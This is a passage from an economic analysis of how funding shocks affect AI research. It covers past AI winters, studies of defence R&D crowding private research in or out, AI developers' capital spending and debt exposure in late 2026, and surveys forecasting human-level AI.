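The opposing view is that researchers mostly had to wait for faster computers, and that computers kept improving because other customers paid for them. Speech recognition fits this view well. In the late 1970s, an IBM program with a 1,000-word vocabulary took about an hour to decode one sentence on a mainframe. If the sentence took five seconds to say, the program needed a computer about 720 times as fast to keep up with the speaker. At the rates Nordhaus measured, the same money would have bought that much computing power by about 1991. A desktop computer cost far less than a mainframe, so dictation at home became practical later. Dragon's founders started building their product in late 1993, when they realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough.

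A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how long a cut in computing budgets could have delayed progress. Computing prices halved every 11 months from 1985 to 1995. At that rate, a laboratory that lost 90% of its computing budget could afford its old level of computing again about three years later. But laboratories also need money to pay researchers, and cheaper computers alone would not re-form a laboratory that had broken up.

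Katja Grace's 2013 study of algorithmic progress in six domains, including chess, Go and factoring large numbers, adds some support for the second view. She found that better algorithms typically contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Progress was mostly smooth from year to year, and chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, including both AI winters. But chess may have been unusually sheltered from funding cuts, because hobbyists and small companies could improve their programs without government grants.

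Neural network research survived partly on small grants. Hinton moved from the United States to Toronto in 1987, in part because he disliked how much American AI research depended on military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported him, and in 2004 it began spending a few hundred thousand dollars a year on a small group of neural network researchers in several countries. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. They had trained their network on two graphics cards made for video games, and sales to gamers had paid for much of the development of those chips.

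This history is easy to over-interpret because the researchers who kept going are famous and those who gave up are not, so nobody knows how many good ideas were lost. In the fields where the timing can be checked, though, computing power seems to have been the main constraint. The AI winters probably delayed particular lines of research by a few years each, much less than one would expect from the gaps in funding.

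### Cuts that followed disappointing results

These cases can't show whether funding cuts slow AI progress, because funders usually withdrew after the research had disappointed them. Machine translation was poor before ALPAC met, and expert systems had serious weaknesses before buyers lost interest.

The Mansfield Amendment and DARPA's shift after 2001 came closer to true funding shocks, because politics and military priorities played a large part in both. But the amendment disqualified none of DARPA's projects, and the later shift did not reduce the agency's total computer science budget. There is therefore no historical example of a deep cut to AI funding while the research was going well, which is the kind of cut a recession could cause today.

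### When AI pays for its own chips

The National Research Council estimates that the government provided roughly three-quarters of the computer field's funding in the 1950s, so a large federal cut would have slowed computing as a whole. By the time of the AI winters, businesses and households were buying most computers. The American government spent $274 million on AI in 1988, less than 1% of world chip sales that year. Researchers who lost their grants could wait a few years and buy better machines at prices that demand from other customers had lowered.

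The companies that made Lisp machines depended on demand from AI and failed when that demand fell, but researchers could move their programs to ordinary workstations. Developers today have no comparable substitute for the specialised chips they use to train the largest models.

A new AI winter could slow the improvement in chips that helped researchers through earlier winters, because AI companies are now among the most important customers for advanced chips and memory. Chips that companies had already bought would reduce the harm at first, because their owners might rent them cheaply to universities and small firms.

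## What defence spending does to civilian research

Military research budgets depend mostly on wars, elections and rivalries between states, so they can grow while private investment is falling. The American government spent $78 billion on defence R&D in 2016, 57% of all its R&D spending, according to *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019). But more military money for a field doesn't necessarily mean more research in total, because companies may cut their own research spending in response.

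### Crowding in and crowding out

Public research money crowds in private research if it leads companies to spend more of their own, and crowds it out if it leads them to spend less. Crowding in can happen when a firm builds a laboratory for a military project and also uses it for commercial work, which makes more commercial projects worthwhile. A contract can also pay for research at a firm that can't borrow, and other firms can learn from the results. The armed forces may also buy a technology while it is still too expensive or unreliable for anyone else, and firms may do extra research in the hope of winning those orders.

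Military spending often begins to crowd out civilian research by competing for people. Suppose military projects push up engineers' pay by 10%, and salaries make up two-thirds of a computer maker's research costs. The company's budget then buys about 6% less research, even if the company does no military work. Secrecy can also limit the benefits of research. Governments can classify research or order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, which prevents other firms from building on the idea and may prevent the inventor from selling it.

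Military funders may also want something too narrow to be useful elsewhere, or more of what they already have. Moretti and colleagues note that large increases in military purchasing usually go to existing technologies, and that many historians think wars slow technological change for this reason.

Crowding in and crowding out can happen at the same time. A defence contract may lead the winning firm to do more research while making research more expensive for everyone else, so studying only the winners can be misleading.

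### Predicting public funding from defence budgets

Comparing industries that get a lot of public money with those that get little isn't enough to show how the money affects private research. If governments support industries that are already thriving, public money will seem to increase private research even if it has no effect, and if they support struggling industries, it will seem to reduce it.

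Moretti and colleagues therefore used what economists call an instrument, a quantity that changes public funding for reasons unrelated to an industry's own research prospects. Their instrument is

predicted defence research = industry's usual share × country's total defence research.

Suppose a country's defence research budget rises by $1 billion after a terrorist attack, and aerospace usually gets 40% of that budget and textiles get 1%. The formula predicts an extra $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles. If private research then grows faster in aerospace than in textiles, after adjusting for how both industries are doing in other countries, the public money is a likely cause.

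Most countries don't publish defence research spending by industry, so the economists used the shares from the United States and France, giving more weight to whichever had the more similar mix of patents. Their data covered 26 industries in 26 rich countries from 1987 to 2009. They also studied about 12,600 French firms between 1980 and 2015.

In the version published in 2025, Moretti and colleagues report that a 10% increase in public funding for an industry or firm leads to 5% to 6% more privately funded research, a figure that comes from the industry data. The working paper's preferred estimate is 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 9%. For individual French firms, the estimate is 1.2%, and the interval just includes zero. The industry figure could be higher because other firms in the industry also respond, but the two estimates come from different countries and periods.

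These percentages translate into very different amounts of money. The extra private research for each extra dollar of public money is the percentage response multiplied by the ratio of private to public research.

| | Private research spending for a 1% rise in public funding | Ratio of private to public research | Extra private research per extra unit of public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average industry, rich countries | +0.52% | about 12 | $6 |
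| American aerospace, 2002 | +0.52% (assumed) | 1.2 | $0.64 |
| French firms | +0.12% | about 7 | €0.85 |

The $6 figure depends on assuming that the same percentage response applies wherever companies already spend far more than the government. In American aerospace, where public money was a large part of the total, the formula implies less than a dollar of extra private research for each public dollar.

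### What the instrument assumes

The method works only if changes in defence budgets affect private research solely through public research funding. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, aircraft makers may have done more research because they expected to sell more military planes. If expected sales explained the result, spending on military wages and on purchases other than research should also have predicted private research, but Moretti and colleagues found that it didn't. The result also held when they controlled for total military spending, although this reduced the sample by more than half.

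Aerospace firms could also have hired engineers away from other industries, which would make research grow faster in aerospace than elsewhere without increasing the national total. This is less likely to explain the whole effect, because the estimates changed little when the economists used only differences between countries and years, ignoring how much each industry usually received.

The economic benefits were modest. American defence research rose from 0.45% to 0.60% of GDP between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised yearly productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points. They expect the effect to be larger over several decades. They did not compare defence research with other public research, so their results don't show that military funding is the best way to encourage innovation.

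### How much goes into scientists' pay

Higher research spending can mean more research or just more expensive research. Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much of the extra money raises pay, because salaries make up most research spending and the number of scientists can't grow quickly. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that his data covered 1968 to 1994 and that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same pay rises.

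Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well such funding works may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme that seems to buy $100 worth of extra research really buys $67 to $77 worth. That is a loss of about a quarter to a third, whereas Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went into higher salaries. The firms that receive the money would still do substantially more research. But firms without government support have to pay the higher wages too, and Goolsbee argued that this directly crowds out their research.

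Moretti and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in their simple comparisons, where research jobs increased more than pay. When they applied their instrument, the estimates for the 26 countries and for French firms were too imprecise to be useful, but the results for French industries still showed jobs rising more than pay. The effect on wages probably depends on how easily researchers can move in from other industries or countries, which varies a lot between fields.

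Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, concluded that paying for more research does little if the number of scientists doesn't rise in response. After increases in American funding for non-defence research, the number of new doctorates in science and engineering did rise by more than 1%, but only after about ten years.

### Returns to defence and civilian research

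That finding comes from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which compared defence and non-defence research directly. Fieldhouse and Mertens recorded every sum of money that Congress approved for research at five large American agencies from 1947 to 2019. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each of 257 large changes in this funding. They excluded 46 that were responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra medical research money in the 2009 stimulus package, and tracked what happened for up to 15 years after each of the others.

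When extra non-defence appropriations raise the total stock of government-funded research by 1% at its peak, business productivity barely changes for several years, then rises to about 0.2% above its earlier path. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that each extra dollar invested in non-defence research adds $1.40 to $2.10 to yearly output, a return of 140% to 210%.

They found little evidence that defence research produced a lasting productivity gain within 15 years. In their main analysis, productivity rose between about two and eight years after the money was approved, but the gain then disappeared. The estimates are very uncertain, so they don't rule out a long-run benefit, which may take longer to appear.

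Private research followed a similar pattern. For each extra dollar of defence research capital, private research capital was up to 85 cents higher after about five years, but later fell to as much as 88 cents below its original path. The fall came as military funding was dwindling. This is consistent with the crowding in that Moretti and colleagues found, because they measured private spending only one year after the public money. Fieldhouse and Mertens' figures also include the effects of other public research, since non-defence research capital rose by up to 93 cents for each extra dollar of defence capital.

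Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that defence research might bring smaller benefits because much of it is secret and more of the money goes into developing products than into basic research. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went into development. For non-defence research, up to 32 cents went into basic research, and that funding lasted longer.

The second explanation looks stronger. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) describes the vast majority of defence R&D as applied and unclassified. Secrecy may still do much harm if it covers the most original work, but it can't directly explain weak results from research that was never secret.

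### The long-run effects of wars

The evidence looks more favourable to military spending over a longer period. Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, used 125 years of American data, including new estimates of government research spending since 1890. They tracked the economy for 15 years after news about future military spending, such as the outbreak of a war.

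Investment and innovation fell in the first few years, as one would expect if the military was competing for the same people and materials. They later rose above their earlier paths. After 15 years, each dollar of extra government spending had produced a total of $1.70 to $2 of extra output. Public research was the only kind of public spending still clearly higher ten years after the news. Antolin-Diaz and Surico argue that this research caused the long-run gains.

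The result depends on big wars. It holds if the economists leave out any one or two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War, but if they leave out all three, the long-run effects are small and statistically insignificant. An ordinary increase in a peacetime defence budget may therefore do much less. The estimates are also based on only about eight separate 15-year periods.

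Fieldhouse and Mertens' data start in 1948, so they exclude both world wars but include Korea. The choice of period therefore can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. The studies also measure different things. Antolin-Diaz and Surico looked at all military spending, including its effects on later civilian research. In a separate test, they found that increases in public research raised productivity even when they had little to do with war. The public research programmes they studied include the moon landings as well as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. So the long-run gains may come from public research in general, and wars are one of the few occasions when governments greatly increase it.

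Research contracts can also change where innovation happens. Gross and Sampat (2023) studied American research programmes during the Second World War and, as Fieldhouse and Mertens summarise, found that the programmes increased the post-war growth of technology clusters and long-term innovation. Specialised firms and engineers attract each other, so a region can keep benefiting after the contracts end. Regional studies can overstate the national benefit because some of those engineers and companies may have moved from other regions, although the national data suggest that such moves don't account for all of the wartime gains.

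### Open and narrow competitions

The effect of military money also depends on what the military asks for. Howell and colleagues studied a US Air Force programme that gives research awards to small firms. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force described exactly what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

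Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the scores produced a ranking with a cut-off for awards. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. The table shows how much winning an open award raised the chance of each outcome, alongside the sample average, which is calculated from the study's figures.

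| Outcome by early 2023 | Average for the sample | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | 7% | +12 percentage points |
| Patent | 11% | +8.9 percentage points |
| Highly original patent | 4% | +7 percentage points |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it made firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme. This suggests that some firms had become specialists in winning small military grants.

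Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places such as Silicon Valley, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Conventional awards led to more patenting when the Air Force described its needs more broadly.

Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked partly because they showed investors that the military might become a large customer. Anduril, a weapons start-up founded in 2017, won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

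The comparison can't show how much the awards increased innovation in the whole economy, because investors who backed a winner might otherwise have backed another start-up, perhaps even one of the firms that narrowly lost. But that possibility doesn't easily explain the difference between open and conventional awards, since conventional winners had the same chance to attract investors and gained nothing.

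### Which effects carry over to AI

The results from 1987 to 2009 can't simply be applied to AI. If companies spent 100 times as much on AI research as the government did, a 0.52% increase in private spending for each 1% increase in public spending would mean $52 of extra private research for every extra public dollar, which is implausible. Large AI companies can already pay for laboratories and raise money from investors, so two of the main reasons for crowding in apply only weakly to them.

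Both reasons apply more strongly to start-ups, and would matter more to everyone if investors withdrew. Military contracts could then keep some research teams together, as long as defence budgets were not cut. The Air Force results suggest that even a small award can help a start-up raise private money, but the firms in the main sample applied in 2017–19, when venture capital was plentiful. An award might do less to attract investors in a recession, when they have little money to spare.

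AI should be a good candidate for open competitions. LSE's *Bottom-up reforms to open up defense research contracting leads to greater innovation* (2021) quotes a 2019 memo in which the Pentagon acknowledged that companies outside the defence industry develop most of the important information technology. Awards from open competitions also had larger relative effects in non-defence industries. Military spending on better general-purpose models pays for something civilian customers also want, whereas fitting an existing model into one type of aircraft would probably add little to AI progress.

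Crowding out is a more serious concern while skilled researchers and chips are scarce. If chip makers are already producing as much as they can, every chip the military buys leaves one fewer for everyone else. At the current growth rate of AI computing power, losing 5% of it to the military would set civilian users back only about two weeks, but losing half would set them back seven months. The loss could be much larger for a single company if the government took over its data centres or hired its best researchers. Over several years, military orders could also help chip makers pay for new factories, offsetting some of the early shortage.

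Chip makers can build factories faster than universities can train large numbers of new researchers. The number of doctorates took ten years to rise, and many AI forecasts put human-level machine intelligence less than ten years away. In the next few years, military projects would therefore have to draw mostly on existing AI researchers or people from nearby fields. Goolsbee's concern about pay would then apply unless AI took over much more of the work.

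Secrecy might do less harm in AI than in a field where researchers publish everything, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. But classification would stop employees from taking what they know to other companies, which is one way ideas still spread. A company also can't sell a classified model to ordinary customers, so the government would have to replace the lost revenue as well as pay for the research.

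## How exposed AI research is to a funding shock today

Private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI research and for the equipment it runs on. Their money comes from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, from lenders and shareholders, and increasingly from customers who use the models. Governments contribute far less. Any one of these sources could shrink on its own, and in late 2026 borrowing is under the most strain.

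### Who pays for the computing power

Five technology companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). That was $31.8 billion, or 16%, more than the cash their operations brought in. In mid-2025, they were spending about 60% of their operating cash this way, which was already a record, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*.

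The four companies other than Oracle may spend as much as $740 billion in all of 2026. The table gives their third-quarter figures from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Free cash flow is the operating cash left after capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
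| Alphabet | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

A company short of cash can usually stop buying back its own shares before it cuts investment. Alphabet and Meta have already stopped buybacks, spending nothing on them in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Amazon hasn't bought back any shares since 2022.

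Borrowing covers much of the gap. *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, a Reuters analysis published by CNA, reports that more than $500 billion of AI-related debt has been issued so far this year. The largest cloud companies raised $279 billion of that, over 2.5 times their total for 2025. Some of the rest was raised by "neoclouds", younger companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and have no older business to support them.

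### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend

Anthropic's customers already cover nearly all of its running costs. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion and its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, according to a company filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but quarterly growth had slowed from 144% to 47%.

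Anthropic's future bills are much larger. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Anthropic had around $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised another $81 billion by selling shares to the public. It could therefore pay the coming year's commitments without borrowing, but it can't pay the later ones unless its revenue keeps growing quickly.

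OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story. It has signed up for around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be about $190 billion a year, almost four times its present revenue. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would last about eight months at that rate. Payments probably start smaller and grow, so the money should last longer.

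OpenAI has also cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation, though investors still valued it at $1.25 trillion. Oracle and Nvidia rely on OpenAI as a major customer, so a missed payment would hurt suppliers that other AI developers also depend on.

OpenAI's revenue slowdown doesn't seem to come from a slowdown in research. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the ECI record in November, but customers had mixed reactions to the new models and didn't increase their spending as OpenAI had expected. If investors withdrew because of the revenue slowdown, that would be close to a true funding shock.

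### The economy and credit markets in December 2026

The United States is not in a recession. Output grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment fell to 4%, partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. The stock market hasn't crashed either. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was up 6.6% for the year on 4 December, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). But some AI-related stocks have fallen sharply. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that Nvidia fell 7.8% on 4 December and that Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years.

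Interest rates are a greater worry. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that investors expect the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise its main rate to about 4.1% on 9 December because inflation is above its 2% target and rising. Central banks often cut rates when markets fall sharply, but the Federal Reserve would find that harder while inflation is rising.

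Lenders already treat AI borrowers very differently from one another. The table shows how much the extra interest on their bonds, compared with safe benchmarks, rose over three months in the Reuters analysis.

| Borrower | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 |

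The yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds is now around 17.5%. At that rate, the interest on money borrowed to buy an AI chip would exceed the chip's price in less than six years, and the chip would usually lose its economic value sooner. CoreWeave plans to avoid borrowing on those terms until at least 2028. Lenders are still willing to fund neoclouds, but they want collateral. CoreWeave expects to pay only 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, which will be secured by Nvidia chips and cover more than 90% of the related spending.

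Guarantees are no longer enough for some banks. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that some lenders hesitated in early November to finance even projects backed by Anthropic or Google, after a one-day fall erased $2.5 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100 share index. Goldman Sachs still expects the largest cloud companies to borrow $420 billion in 2027, over 60% more than its estimate for this year.

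AI spending now also supports the wider economy. The Los Angeles Times credits the investment boom with new jobs in factories and construction, and Deutsche Bank warned in September 2025 that the United States might already have been in recession without it. A sharp spending cut by AI companies could therefore help cause a recession, which would reduce the profits that pay for the rest of their investment.

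### How a crash would reach research

A fall in share prices first makes new money more expensive, because a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Researchers keep the chips they already have. If its shares fell far enough, Anthropic might also have to offer more cash to keep the staff who hold its 1.77 billion outstanding stock options.

Lenders would then cut off the weakest borrowers, which include companies that build data centres for others. Anthropic warned in its filing that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing or credit support. If that support disappeared or became more expensive, contracted compute could be delayed, cost more, shrink or never arrive, according to Shetti and Basil's *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*. A developer can therefore lose compute because of a supplier's debts even when its own finances are sound.

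A credit crisis could hurt research sooner than a fall in demand would. If customers cut back, developers could move idle chips to research, as they could in an ordinary recession. If demand stayed high while construction stalled, developers would have to turn away paying customers to free up chips for experiments. A similar but smaller shortage occurred in the third quarter, when demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity and the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. A company with less cash might have cut experiments instead.

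Pressure from shareholders could have a similar effect. In Bank of America's November survey, only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020, and 52% expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut within six months. Company managers who need to show a profit quickly would tend to favour products they can sell now over large training runs and speculative research. However, none of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed planned to cut their company's AI budget, though they answered between May and July, before the autumn sell-off.

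A leading developer would probably make researchers' jobs one of its last cuts, because chips cost more than salaries and rivals would quickly hire any good researchers it laid off. Small start-ups have less choice, since payroll may be the only large cost they can reduce.

### Why the effects would arrive late

It can take years to turn money into compute. Epoch AI estimated the "lead time" between deciding to invest and having working equipment for increasingly large projects by a single AI developer.

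| What the developer needs | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

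Elon Musk's company xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion is likely to take four or five years. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to construction time, though these figures are rough.

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead. If markets crashed this month, most of the compute it expects in 2027 would probably still arrive, since the suppliers have already bought land and equipment. The shortage would start in 2028, because companies would have begun building fewer data centres in 2027. Cancelling a chip factory in 2027 would reduce the supply of chips in 2031 or 2032.

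A second reason for delay is that existing chips keep running. AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months, so around 70% of the computing power in use is less than a year old. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power today and nobody retires any chips. The table shows how many units it would have later, depending on how much companies buy each year.

| Yearly purchases | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
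|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing at the recent pace | 328 | 1,077 | 3,533 |
| Stay at last year's level | 170 | 239 | 309 |
| Fall to half of last year's level | 135 | 170 | 204 |
| Stop | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even if purchases halved, researchers would have a third more compute after a year, but they would be about nine months behind the old trend. After two years, they would be about 19 months behind. A crash could therefore look harmless for a while, especially since developers would still be training models they had planned before it.

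Old chips might also become cheap. The Bulletin article quotes Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy expert at Princeton, who argues that cheap three-year-old chips won't help newcomers challenge the technology giants, which can afford the latest ones. AI chips also wear out quickly, unlike the optical fibre that companies bought cheaply after the dot-com crash of 2000 and used for decades. He is probably right about competition at the frontier, but cheap old chips would still help universities and small firms. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, a three-year-old chip is a better buy than a new one once its price falls below about 46% of the original, before counting electricity.

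Power plants and transmission lines last much longer. They could sit partly idle after a crash and then speed up the recovery, because data-centre builders already struggle to get enough electricity.

Some planned data centres would open late even without a funding shock. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* reports that Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for next year, and about half of that planned for the year after, to open on time. It also reports that local opposition stopped or delayed projects worth nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. If lenders withdrew from a project that couldn't get power or permission, research would lose no capacity that it would otherwise have received. Cancellations are also a poor measure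 of financial trouble, because projects can be cancelled for reasons other than funding.

### Could the largest companies keep investing?

A commenter on an article by Todd argued that the end of an AI boom would slow AI progress much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. AI progress relies on exponential growth in compute and in the number of researchers, which relies on exponential growth in investment. By contrast, Apple held over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so extra money would have done little for the iPhone.

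Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought shares could crash without such a fall, because the biggest technology companies earn steady revenue from other businesses. He added that past investment had already secured much of the next couple of years' growth in compute, and that further advances might attract new investment before a cut took effect. The commenter changed their mind, but Todd had become less confident that investment would hold up, because companies now borrow more and spend a larger share of their revenue.

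If the five companies could raise no outside money and had to fund their spending from operating cash, those with a shortfall would, by a rough estimate, have to cut $50 billion a quarter between them. Assuming Microsoft spent no more than it does now, total spending would fall by about 22%, to $180 billion a quarter, which is still 70% more than a year ago. The companies could also draw on their cash reserves, so the drop might be smaller at first.

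A funding shock would reduce the growth of spending more than its current level. Operating cash at the four largest companies rose 24% over the past year, while their capital spending rose 93%. If spending could grow only as fast as cash, and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 30% a year, purchases of computing power would double about every 17 months instead of every seven. Under the delay rule, each year at that pace would set progress back by around seven months if all progress depended on compute, and by half as much if half of it did.

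This test assumes that operating cash would hold up. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in the past year, partly by selling compute to AI companies. Anthropic alone has promised to pay Google about $121 billion and Amazon about $110 billion. If AI start-ups couldn't pay, the tech giants would lose some of their steady revenue. A crash would therefore probably slow AI substantially, mainly by stopping the rapid growth in compute, but the largest companies could keep a lot of research going. OpenAI looks more exposed than Google or Anthropic because it loses more money and depends on Oracle, the large cloud company that bond investors trust least.

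Predictions that money would soon run short have a poor record. In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that compute growth would soon slow and might already be slowing, because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, equivalent to a doubling every five months.

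CSET was right that developers couldn't keep up that pace, since training compute has more recently doubled every six to ten months. But it also expected developers to move away from using ever more compute, and they relied on it more. Epoch AI later argued, similarly, that investors would expand in steps and wait longer for results as projects grew. At the old pace, a developer would have had a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. Both forecasts underestimated how much investors would pay, and capital spending by the largest companies nearly doubled again in 2026. Still, the companies could increase spending in 2022 and 2025 without using all their operating cash, and most no longer can.

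### Military budgets and government permission

Defence contracts with AI developers are small compared with these sums. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which Anthropic now earns in about 26 hours. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of it was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles rather than AI models. The five technology companies spend that much on property and equipment in less than six days.

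China does not publish a comparable figure. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown used public purchasing records to estimate that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old and leaves out secret purchases, but actual spending would have to be many times higher to rival what American companies spend.

Military money therefore couldn't easily replace private investment after a crash. To fill the $50 billion quarterly gap in the rough test above, the American government would have to spend about $200 billion a year, 15 times its 2026 request for autonomous systems. It could keep a few research teams or one strategically important company going for much less.

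Governments have far more influence through granting or refusing permission. In November, the United States announced that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would need a licence to buy advanced American AI chips. Data centres anywhere that lease a lot of compute to Chinese companies must get a separate licence within 90 days. According to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, lenders then delayed, reconsidered or refused loans for several data-centre companies. Four of these loans total about $7.8 billion, almost ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon's four contracts from 2025.

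Analysts at S&P Global Ratings expect lenders to remain cautious even if the government reverses the rule. The rule was aimed at Chinese companies' access to chips, so it could help American developers, who might get the chips that can't go to Malaysia. Chinese AI may be less exposed to a market crash. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society told the Bulletin that China focuses more on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services, where companies can measure the gains, than on frontier models for their own sake.

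American developers can lose permission too. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors, and Anthropic sued. The contract was worth about a day of Anthropic's current revenue, but the designation could have driven away many more customers. Any such loss did not stop the company's revenue from growing 144% in the second quarter.

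Governments could also affect research by diverting chips or staff to the military. Ordering chip makers to serve the armed forces first could slow civilian research without changing anyone's budget, and companies couldn't quickly overcome the shortage by spending more. So far, export licences have had a much clearer effect on AI investment than military purchases.

### Cuts to public science

The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's 2026 budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress instead approved about $8.75 billion. The proposed cut equaled about two days of capital spending by the five technology companies, so it could hardly have changed how much compute frontier developers have.

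A cut of that size would have had more effect on the supply of researchers. CSET argued in 2022 that if compute growth slowed, governments should focus on training and keeping talented researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power. Universities do much of this training with public grants. If those grants disappeared, AI companies might benefit at first by hiring scientists who had lost their funding. The shortage of new researchers would come later, because the number of doctorates responds to funding only after about ten years.

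## How acceleration and funding shocks change forecasts of AI surpassing humans

Most published forecasts of when AI will reach human level assume that research continues without serious interruption. They still differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about whether progress will keep speeding up and partly because "human-level" can mean anything from writing software to doing every job.

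### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences three times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, and Grace and colleagues later compared it with the other two.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
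| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do all occupations by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Progress faster in second half of time in field | 67% | 56% | 60% |

The last round closed in October 2023, almost a year before the first reasoning models came out, so these dates are weak evidence of what researchers expect now.

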